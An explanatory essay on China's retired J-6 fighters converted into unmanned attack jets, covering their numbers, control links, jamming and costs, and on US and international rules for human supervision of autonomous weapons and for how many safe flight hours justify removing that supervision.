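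The War Zone's *Chinese Airbase Right Across From Taiwan Operating Again After Major Upgrades* includes images of J-6s at Longtian in 2009 and 2018, so their presence there alone is not a sign that China has recently begun preparing for war.

Aita also traces the jets to a possible source at Baofeng, an inland airfield in Henan Province. An image from November 2022 shows a large number of J-6s there, parked so that crews could tow them away. Rice (2022) described what appears to be the same airfield more than three years before Aita, in *Hardened Shelters and UCAVs*. Rice uses the name Lushan, but the coordinates are within about 100 metres of Aita's. Rice calls the site a conversion facility, counts 235 old aircraft there in December 2021, and reports that production seems to have risen sharply in 2017.

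The two descriptions are compatible, but neither Rice nor Aita could see inside the hangar. The local government describes the site as an exhibition hall and storage centre for retired military aircraft, many of them still airworthy. Old Il-28 bombers are also parked there, so a J-6 at Baofeng may not be waiting for conversion.

Analysts can see in satellite images that J-6s are at these places, but they have to infer nearly everything else, including whether a jet has an autopilot, whether its engines run and what its mission is. The Mitchell Institute's *J-6 Technical Data* nevertheless lists the aircraft's status as "Used as attack drone".

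That inference is reasonable, because the J-6 has left front-line service, which makes its presence beside modern fighters hard to explain otherwise, and the Changchun board listed attack as a possible use. But the board also listed target practice, and some of the parked jets could be there to draw fire. Aita's description of the jets at Longtian does not quite match the Changchun conversion, because the Longtian jets carry auxiliary fuel tanks and the Changchun jet had its external tanks removed. Crews may have fitted tanks to fly the jets between bases, or the parked jets may differ from the one on display.

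There is even less evidence for types other than the J-6. A board at the 2018 Zhuhai air show covered conversions of the Q-5, J-7 and J-8 as well as the J-6, but The Aviationist had seen no pictures of an unmanned J-7 or J-8 by September 2025. In December 2026, the Chinese military commentator Fu Qianshao said that China had explored turning retired J-5s, J-6s and J-7s into targets or other unmanned aircraft. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026) quotes no figures from him and no mention of attack. China's defence ministry did not answer Lague's questions.

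### How many there are

The published numbers measure different things:

| Number | What it counts | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Converted J-6s | December 2016 | A Chinese news article that dismissed a rumour of 3,000, cited by Aita |
| 235 | Old aircraft of several types at Baofeng | December 2021 | Rice's study of satellite images |
| 580 | J-6Ws in the air force | April 2022 | A researcher's database of Chinese air force units, used by Rice |
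| More than 500 | Converted J-6s | March 2026 | Dahm's estimate |
| 200 or more | Converted jets near the strait | March 2026 | Dahm's estimate, from open sources and satellite images |

Dahm's two figures are consistent, since the jets near the strait would be part of the larger total. The Chinese figure could also have been right in 2016 if production rose the following year. The aircraft has also served as a target, and it is unclear whether the totals include jets that Chinese forces have since shot down in training.

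The figure of 580 jets in Rice's database looks the most precise but is hard to confirm. The database assigns 340 of them to a single unit at an airfield in Fujian. Rice could not find that many in recent images and doubted that the airfield's shelters could hold the rest. He suggests that China may have hidden the missing jets in hardened shelters elsewhere. The database may also be wrong. Rice estimates that nearly 100 shelters at the bases he studied could each hold one to three small jets, but this does not show how many jets are actually there.

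Army Recognition's figure of about 600 conversions by 2022 is close to Rice's total plus the 20 more jets he expected that November. The figure may have come from his paper, and if so, it isn't independent support.

The best-supported conclusion is that China has converted several hundred J-6s and keeps many of them near Taiwan, but nobody outside China has shown how many of them can fly.

### Who controls the jet after launch

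Rice's database lists two ground control stations for every five aircraft. He says the details of these stations seem to be unknown and recommends further research into how the jets are controlled. According to The Aviationist, it was unclear whether the Changchun jet was autonomous or remotely operated.

Dahm told Reuters that the jets would fly into their targets. In Lague's paraphrase, he expects China to use them more like cruise missiles than like autonomous or remotely controlled drones. A cruise missile typically uses onboard navigation equipment to steer itself along a route that people load before launch. This is a prediction about how China would use the jets, and Dahm has not published evidence about their radios or software.

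His prediction is compatible with the ground stations in Rice's database. Crews could use a station to load the route, check the aircraft and supervise the takeoff, then leave the jet to fly by itself. Continuous remote control would be harder to organise because, at two stations for every five jets, 200 jets in the air would need 80 stations working at once.

A jet converted for one-way attack would be automatic, rather than autonomous like the AI agents in the VENOM F-16s, because people would have chosen its route and target. They would be in the loop for those choices and for the launch. After launch, someone who could still call off the attack over the link would be on the loop. If the jet had no link, or had lost it, everyone would be out of the loop until it crashed.

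A flight of 150 nautical miles at 500 knots takes 18 minutes. In that time, a government could agree to a ceasefire, or staff could discover that they had loaded the wrong coordinates. With a QF-16, the controller could turn the jet around or the safety staff could destroy it. If a one-way jet had no link, its operators could only warn people at the target.

Checking the plan before launch therefore matters more. According to Chinese media reports cited by Rice, preparing 50 of the jets takes two hours. One officer checking all 50 routes in that time would have less than two and a half minutes for each. Planners could check the routes months earlier, but a route that was safe then might lead to a building full of refugees by the time of launch. A person who approves 50 attacks at once is formally in the loop for each, but may know little about most of them.

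Jets could also crash because of faults after launch. At the QF-4's rate of roughly one accidental loss per hundred unmanned flights, a launch of 200 jets would result in about two crashes. J-6s are older and might crash more often. A failed takeoff would most endanger the jets' own ground crews and the residents of the surrounding towns.

Engineers could replace some of the missing supervision by storing a boundary on the jet, like the geofence in the Guardrails tests, and having the flight end automatically if the jet crossed it. This would work without a radio, provided the jet's position data were accurate. Nothing published indicates whether the J-6W has such a boundary or any kind of termination system.

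### Why the link may not survive

Jamming means drowning out a radio signal with a stronger one. The power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so an attacking jet's link gets worse as it flies away from its controller and towards a jammer. Suppose the controller is 100 miles behind the jet, the jammer is 10 miles ahead, and both transmit with equal power in all directions:

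jamming power ÷ command power = (100 ÷ 10)² = 100

The jamming arrives 100 times as strong as the command signal. Antennas that point towards the controller and signals that hop between frequencies can make up much of the difference. Encryption prevents an intruder from issuing commands but does not remove noise.

Flying low also weakens the link because it takes the jet below the controller's radio horizon. Another aircraft could relay the signal, but in a war it would itself be a target.

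Controlling many jets at once strains both the radio channel and the people using it. If a channel can carry 50 updates a second, five jets can each receive ten, but 200 jets would each receive only one every four seconds. A jet at 500 knots covers more than half a nautical mile in that time. That rate is enough for ordering a jet to turn back, but much too slow for flying it by hand. Controlling 200 jets would also require at least 50 people, because one QF-16 controller can reportedly manage no more than four.

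The designers of any one-way attack aircraft have to decide what it does when the control link fails. A target drone can circle until contact returns, and range staff can destroy it if contact does not. A defender could defeat an attack aircraft that did the same by jamming its link. If the aircraft continues to its target, jamming the link will not stop it, but its own side can no longer call off the attack. This gives a military a strong reason to make the aircraft independent of its operators, even if it would prefer to keep that option.

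As a compromise, designers could let the jet continue without a link but obey any recall order that gets through, or they could require a final confirmation before it crosses a certain line. The second option keeps a person in the loop for longer, but jamming could still stop the attack by blocking the confirmation.

It is not clear how China has dealt with this problem. According to the 2018 Zhuhai board, the conversions had better resilience in "complex electromagnetic environments", a phrase that normally covers jamming. The jets could have a radio link that is harder to jam, or they could navigate without a link, but no published test supports either explanation.

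### The military case

Retired jets are attractive mainly because they already exist. China built more than 4,500 J-6s between 1958 and 1986, according to Asia Times. An unmanned J-6 is still fast and about as large on radar as a piloted fighter, so defenders may have to shoot at it even if it carries no weapon. A senior Taiwanese security official told Lague that the jets are meant mainly to exhaust Taiwan's air defences in the first wave of an attack. Peter Layton, a retired Australian air force officer, said that the small interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Russia would not work against the jets, and that defenders would need "a proper expensive missile".

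How favourable it is for China to trade a converted jet for an interceptor depends on which missile Taiwan fires. Asia Times prices an American PAC-3 at $3.7 million and Taiwan's Tien Kung-3 at $620,000. China has not published the cost of a J-6 conversion. At the roughly $1.1 million per jet that the US Air Force paid in one QF-16 order, a J-6W would cost slightly less than two Tien Kung-3s and far less than one PAC-3. The actual cost could be much lower, since a one-way jet doesn't need a usable cockpit or equipment to measure how closely missiles miss it.

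Supply may matter more than price, because Taiwan could not quickly replace the missiles it fired. Asia Times cites an estimate that Taiwan has 1,200 to 1,800 interceptors and would need 1,400 to 2,000, at two per jet, to counter 700 to 1,000 J-6s. That is more jets than Rice or Dahm counted. The 200 that Dahm places near the strait would use up 400 interceptors, which is still a serious loss when more capable missiles and aircraft are arriving too.

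Rice mentions a less obvious advantage of unmanned jets, which is that they have no pilot on board who could defect. In the 1990s, so many Chinese pilots defected that the air force fitted its aircraft with devices to prevent it. At a base near Taiwan, a commander may therefore see removing the pilot as a way to gain control over the aircraft.

### Doubts about the concept

The youngest J-6s are about 40 years old. Rice argues that unmanned jets need less upkeep because no pilots practise in them, so they can stay in shelters for long periods. Less flying does reduce routine wear, but seals, fuel systems and engines can also deteriorate in storage. EurAsian Times describes J-6s at one base as mothballed rather than operational. If only 120 of the 200 jets could take off, defenders would need 160 fewer interceptors, at two per jet.

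The bases are also within reach of a counterattack, and Dahm considers those closest to the strait vulnerable. He told Reuters that the idea is to launch all the drones in the first hours of an operation. If launching is the last decision people can make, and waiting risks losing the jets on the ground, commanders have a reason to decide quickly.

No accuracy figures for the J-6W appear to be public. Accuracy matters little if the jet's job is to draw missile fire, but a great deal if it has to hit a particular building and not the one next door. Sources disagree on how much it can carry. The Mitchell Institute gives 1,102 pounds (500 kilograms), while a newspaper figure quoted by Asia Times is half that. A stored route can only take the jet to a fixed place. To hit a moving ship, it would need a suitable sensor or new instructions by radio, and the Changchun board listed neither.

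Finally, China can use each jet only once and no longer builds them. The models that Fan and Liang saw at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026 suggest a different approach, a new light fighter designed from the start in piloted and unmanned versions.

### Conversions in other countries

There are few recent examples elsewhere, and the best known did not involve fighters. Azerbaijan flew unmanned An-2s, slow propeller-driven biplanes, during the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict. According to Army Recognition, they were meant to expose Armenian air defences and use up their missiles. Analysts expect the J-6W to serve as a decoy in a similar way, but an An-2 is far slower than a jet and much easier to shoot down, so its record is weak evidence of how a jet would fare.

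Aita notes that Ukraine has used outdated drones as cruise missiles against Russia. These aircraft were built to fly without a pilot, so Ukraine did not have to replace one, but they show that a military under pressure will use old airframes it would otherwise scrap.

No other air force appears to have deployed retired jet fighters in large numbers for one-way attack. The nearest American precedents are the B-17s of Project Aphrodite and the Hellcats of 1952, which crews in other aircraft steered towards their targets. If Dahm is right about the J-6W, people will have less control over it in flight than they had over those propeller-driven aircraft.

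## How long human supervision should last

Two people at a console supervise a single QF-16 flying without a pilot on board, while China's J-6W may fly unsupervised after takeoff. How long supervision should last depends partly on whom it protects. Supervising a jet's flight protects bystanders by keeping it away from houses, boats and airliners, while supervising its use of force means controlling whom or what it attacks.

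An air force can keep human supervision of flying without human supervision of target choice, or the reverse. The QF-16 carries no weapons, so its controllers supervise only its flight. A typical cruise missile steers itself, but a person has chosen its target. Different rules govern flying and targeting, and proof that a jet can fly safely alone is little help in deciding whether it should pick targets.

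### Rules for supervising flight

The US military decides for itself whether its aircraft are airworthy. Air Force engineers compare each design with the criteria in the military handbook MIL-HDBK-516, which covers aircraft with and without pilots. A senior official then accepts whatever risk remains. An aircraft that does not meet some of the criteria can still fly under restrictions, for example only over a test range.

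A military unit normally needs separate permission, called a certificate of waiver or authorization, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly an aircraft with no pilot aboard in shared airspace, outside restricted areas. The certificate sets out where the aircraft may fly and what it must do if it loses its link. FAA guidance from the years when Boeing was developing the QF-16 allowed such aircraft in shared airspace only if a pilot could redirect them, except after a lost link.

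The 1944 Chicago Convention obliges governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their military aircraft flying over international waters. China and the United States are both parties. China does not appear to have published its airworthiness criteria for the J-6W.

Like the test ranges' casualty limits, these rules depend heavily on where the jet flies, so an air force could remove the supervisor over empty sea long before it could over a town. None of the rules sets a number of flight hours after which the supervisor may leave.

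### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

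The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with weapons that have a human in the loop, and includes "fire and forget" missiles among them. People may be unable to call such a missile back, in which case they are in the loop only for choosing the target.

The directive's central requirement is that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and US officials have said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to control them manually. Human judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

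The more concrete requirements concern testing and approval. Developers must show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If the system changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again.

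Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Some systems that defend bases, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

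Applied to the aircraft in question, the 2023 text gives uneven results:

| Aircraft | Does the directive apply? | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| QF-16 used as a target | No, because it is unarmed | No |
| F-16 flown by an AI agent, without weapons | No | No |
| FQ-44 whose operator selects each target | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| FQ-44 that selects targets for itself | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Normally yes, twice |
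| An American jet like the J-6W, sent to coordinates that people chose | Probably, as a semi-autonomous weapon | Probably not |

The last two rows are hypothetical. They show that the need for review depends on who selects the target, so a small drone that picks its own targets would need a review even though a large jet that nobody can recall might not.

In an earlier version of the directive, the Department of Defense prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets for themselves if communications failed. They could still attack a target that an authorised person had already chosen. The policy section of the 2023 text is more general. It requires a weapon that cannot attack as intended to stop or ask for instructions.

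### A revision that may or may not exist

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House order, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also calls for faster adoption of AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

The deadline was 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can check. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. By law, it must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days.

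Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the Pentagon's plan to revise its autonomous weapons policy. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that friendly fire or civilian deaths could lead allies to withdraw access to their bases. He said this would give an adversary a reason to provoke such incidents by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

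Some members of Congress want to put the rules into law, so that a defense secretary could not change them alone. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft that would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would be useful because all the aircraft described so far are hard to judge without such data. The draft also urges the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as it can. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

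### Chinese policy and the talks in Geneva

China said at the 2018 UN talks on autonomous weapons that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper, China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

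If a weapon must have all five characteristics, as the wording suggests, the ban would cover very little. A J-6W flying a stored route without a link would be lethal and perhaps impossible to stop, but people would have chosen its target, and it would not learn in flight. China could therefore support this ban and still launch the jet.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Governments gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly,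 while the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that cites Newsweek. The treaty works by consensus, so a single government can block a result in 2028 too.

Until then, the existing laws of war apply. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. One of these precautions is to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Nobody can cancel a jet's attack remotely without a communications link, though the same is true of many missiles that armies already use lawfully.

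### Keeping a person able to intervene

Some organisations want people to keep control over the use of force permanently. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots call for binding prohibitions and controls in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026). They fear unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and weaker accountability when attacks go wrong. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban any autonomous weapon that targets people or that people cannot meaningfully control. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest.

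None of these demands has an end date, because better software would not settle who is responsible for a death. Frank Kendall took a similar view when he was Secretary of the Air Force. After his flight in the X-62A, he said that people would always oversee the use of weapons.

These groups are concerned with the use of force. For flight, the main argument for permanent supervision is that designers can program a response to a failure they anticipate, such as a failed gyro, but not to one that nobody has imagined.

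A serious problem with this position is that the law can require someone to be able to intervene without making it possible in practice. People are bad at watching for rare faults, data links fail, and a crash can take only eight seconds. A supervisor who is bound to fail may serve mainly as someone to blame. The rule could also lead to more civilian deaths if a machine identified targets better than a person. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians, but the paper does not record how the technology has performed in combat.

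The objection weakens the argument from unforeseen failure more than the argument from responsibility. A person can catch an unforeseen fault only if they can see it and act in time. But an officer who chooses a target, checks the route and orders the launch can be responsible for the attack without watching the jet fly. Responsibility is therefore a good reason for people to keep deciding whether to attack, but a weaker reason to keep someone at a console throughout the flight.

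### Withdrawing supervision one task at a time

Another approach is to remove people from each task once there is enough evidence that the machine does it safely. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has described a version of this for the use of force. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that he can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that he said people first need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

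The Air Force already lets computers do some of the flying. Controllers could land the QF-4 by hand, but the QF-16 lands itself while they watch. The Air Force also trusts automatic ground collision avoidance to override its own pilots in a dive. But no one has let the QF-16's computers decide whether a damaged jet can fly home.

A military can also let a machine do less than it is capable of. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Its manufacturer, Anduril, marketed it with an operator on the loop, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. A military can easily withdraw this kind of supervision, including too early, because nobody has to redesign the drone.

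This position avoids an all-or-nothing choice, but it works only if someone can collect enough evidence. For rare and serious failures, that can take longer than the aircraft stays in service.

### How many safe hours are enough

Suppose losses happen at a steady rate, r per flight hour, and independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in N hours is then:

chance of no losses = e^(−r × N)

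To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5 per cent. That gives r × N = 3, or very nearly, so:

95 per cent upper limit on the loss rate = 3 ÷ N

Showing a rate below one loss per 100,000 hours therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a loss. If one jet crashes, it takes about 474,000 hours, and if two crash, about 630,000.

The piloted F-16 would almost certainly fail this test. The US Air Force has lost roughly three F-16s per 100,000 flight hours over the aircraft's whole service, and between one and two in recent years. At 1.5 losses per 100,000 hours, a fleet would have about a 1 per cent chance of flying 300,000 hours without a loss. An aircraft would need a true rate of about one loss per million hours to have roughly a three-in-four chance of passing.

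The QF-4's record was far worse than either. It had one accidental loss per hundred unmanned flights, which at 1.2 hours a flight is more than 800 losses per 100,000 hours. A converted jet would need a loss rate almost 300 times lower to match the F-16's lifetime average.

The acceptable crash rate also depends on where the jet flies, because a crash over empty water harms nobody. The Range Commanders Council's criteria for unmanned aircraft allow less than one expected casualty per million flight hours. In the earlier illustration, a crash caused an average of 0.0005 casualties over the sea and 0.5 over countryside. With no termination system, the jet would just meet the limit if it crashed once every 500 hours over the sea or once every 500,000 hours over countryside.

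The table shows how long it would take to demonstrate each rate with 50 jets that each fly 300 hours a year:

| Standard | Highest loss rate per 100,000 hours | Hours needed without a loss | Time for 50 jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty limit over the sea | 200 | 1,500 | About 5 weeks |
| F-16's lifetime average | 3 | 100,000 | About 7 years |
| One loss per 100,000 hours | 1 | 300,000 | 20 years |
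| Casualty limit over countryside | 0.2 | 1,500,000 | 100 years |

An air force could therefore gather enough evidence within weeks to leave a jet unsupervised over empty sea, but might never gather enough to do so over inhabited land. Testers would want a safety margin, because the number of boats below and the area a crash would endanger are uncertain.

### Hours flown with a supervisor

Nearly all the early flight hours will be supervised. A perfect record on those flights does not show that the controller is unnecessary, because the controller may have prevented crashes.

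Testers can partly account for the crashes that supervision prevents by recording every intervention and using the flight data to work out what would have happened without it. If a fleet flies 300,000 hours with no losses, but controllers step in 30 times and ten of those jets would otherwise have crashed, the loss rate without supervision would be about 3.3 per 100,000 hours. Some interventions will be hard to classify, because a pilot who takes over early never finds out whether the agent would have recovered.

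This method also measures how much supervision helps. If controllers intervene 30 times, causing two crashes and preventing none, the air force should end supervision sooner.

### What simulation can add

A computer can simulate 300,000 flight hours in days, but all those hours share the same assumptions. If the simulator leaves out a kind of icing that causes half of the real losses, even a million simulated hours will give no information about those losses.

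Simulation is more convincing when engineers use it to study what follows a known fault:

loss rate from a fault = how often the fault occurs × chance that it destroys the jet

Suppose ground tests show that a gyro fails once in 10,000 hours. Engineers could then start 300 simulated flights with a failed gyro, at different heights and speeds. If the software saves the jet every time, the chance of losing a jet after a gyro fails is probably below 1 per cent, which would put the loss rate from gyro failures below one per million flight hours. Waiting for 300 real gyro failures would take about three million flight hours.

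Simulating faults could have been a good way to test the QF-4's autopilot, which crashed two jets after its attitude sensors failed. But simulation covers only the faults that engineers think to include, and it is useful only if the simulated jet responds to them as a real one would. The main reason to keep a person watching the flight is the chance of an unforeseen fault, which engineers can't include in the tests.

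### What happens when the software changes

A flight record strictly applies only to the software that produced it. If the fleet of 50 jets receives new software every three months, it flies each version for about 3,750 hours. Even if no jets are lost in that time, the record shows only that the version's loss rate is below 80 per 100,000 hours. The engineers in DARPA's dogfight programme changed their software far more often than every three months.

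Discarding the old record after every small correction would be too strict, because most of the code and nearly all of the aircraft stay the same. But nobody can say in general how much of the record to keep. Retraining a neural network to fix one behaviour can unintentionally change others. Officials make a similar judgment under Directive 3000.09, which requires new approval for an armed system if its algorithms differ "substantially" from the version they reviewed.

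One remedy is for engineers to leave the run-time assurance monitor unchanged when they rewrite the AI agent, so that the monitor builds up its own record. Automatic ground collision avoidance made 1,670 test recoveries without a failure, which by the same rule puts its failure rate below about one in 560. That record may not apply to a new version of the agent if it puts the jet into situations in which the monitor has not been tested.

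Another objection is that controllers who no longer fly the jet lose practice, and an air force that stops training them cannot quickly bring them back when a serious fault appears. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon study how AI affects essential military skills. A cautious air force might keep a small group of trained controllers after removing them from routine flights, and decide in advance what kind of accident would return them to those flights.

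### Flying on when the link fails

Some planners accept that combat aircraft will sometimes have to fly and fight without supervision. Targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also quotes a passage about AI starting actions while people monitor them, which would move people from in the loop to on the loop.

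A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This statement about current practice is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future. US officials have also said the country may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

Jamming is a different problem from speed, because a controller whose link is jammed may have plenty of time to decide but no way to send the decision. In very fast combat, the controller may be too slow even if the link works. The directive's exemption for defence against sudden or massed attacks already allows for this, but only with an operator supervising. Jamming is the harder case for an attacking jet because it cuts off the operator altogether.

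Russia may already have a weapon built for such conditions. According to Just Security, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. It can operate without a radio link and can reportedly find and attack targets by itself.

One objection to this position is that the conditions that cut supervisors off from the drone also make it more likely to go wrong. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the Pentagon's directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. Suppose a drone picks the wrong target in 1 per cent of attacks when nothing interferes with it, and an operator catches four in five of those mistakes, leaving a final error rate of 0.2 per cent. If jamming and decoys raise the drone's error rate to 5 per cent and also cut off the operator, the final rate is 5 per cent,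 which is 25 times as high. These numbers are invented, but the effects of more mistakes and no operator to catch them would multiply in any real case.

Supporters can answer that a military might lose the battle if its aircraft turned back every time the enemy jammed them. This is a good argument for letting a jet keep flying, but a much weaker one for letting it choose whom to attack, because people can choose the target before the link fails, as the earlier version of Directive 3000.09 required. In June 2025, Ukrainian operators used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. The operators selected the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security, and each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal.

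A choice of target is also more likely to be out of date the longer the aircraft flies alone after it is made. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the Ukraine war fly themselves for the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds, and a jet at 500 knots in about two, so the target has little time to change. At that speed, a converted fighter that crosses 150 nautical miles without a link flies alone for 18 minutes.

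### Fighters built without a cockpit

Air forces are now buying jets built without room for a safety pilot. The Turkish manufacturer Baykar announced in November 2026 that Turkey's security forces had accepted the first three Kizilelma uncrewed fighters, after about 600 test and training sorties. Newdick (2026), in *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational*, reports that a Kizilelma hit a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile in November 2025, and that two flew autonomously in close formation a month later.

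If none of the 600 sorties ended in a loss, the rule of three puts the loss rate below one in 200 sorties, which would be better than the QF-4's record. But even if every sortie had lasted three hours, 1,800 flight hours would only be enough to put the rate below about 167 losses per 100,000 hours, a limit more than 50 times the F-16's lifetime average. The true rate may be far lower, but Turkey has accepted the aircraft long before there are enough flight hours to show that.

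It is also unclear, Newdick writes, to what extent the Kizilelma can find, identify and engage hostile aircraft independently. This matters because a typical mission takes the jet 500 nautical miles from base, beyond the reach of direct radio contact. At its operating altitude of 25,000 feet, the radio horizon from a 100-foot antenna is about 207 nautical miles. Beyond that, its operators need a satellite or a relay aircraft to stay in contact, or the jet has to fly alone.

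The US Air Force is buying two types of uncrewed aircraft, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, to fly alongside piloted fighters. It awarded production contracts for both in June 2026. The FQ-42 prototype had first flown ten months earlier, and the FQ-44 prototype eight months earlier. A prototype that flew three hours every day for ten months would have logged about 900 hours. In September, the first aircraft went to an experimental unit that is working out how to use them.

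No accident rate appears to be public for the Kizilelma, the FQ-42 or the FQ-44, and their flight records are too short to give a precise one.

People supervise the American jets less closely in flight than they do a QF-16. Anduril's prototype has flown semi-autonomously since its first flight, with a person ordering the takeoff and landing but nobody steering from the ground. TWZ has also reported that an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit. A pilot doing this must also fly the F-22, and so has less attention to spare for a fault in the FQ-44 than Mudge and a co-pilot, who have only one target drone to control.

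The Air Force has kept tighter control over weapons, and a human operator must make the decision to fire. As with the Altius, this is largely a matter of policy, which the Pentagon could change much faster than it could build a new aircraft.
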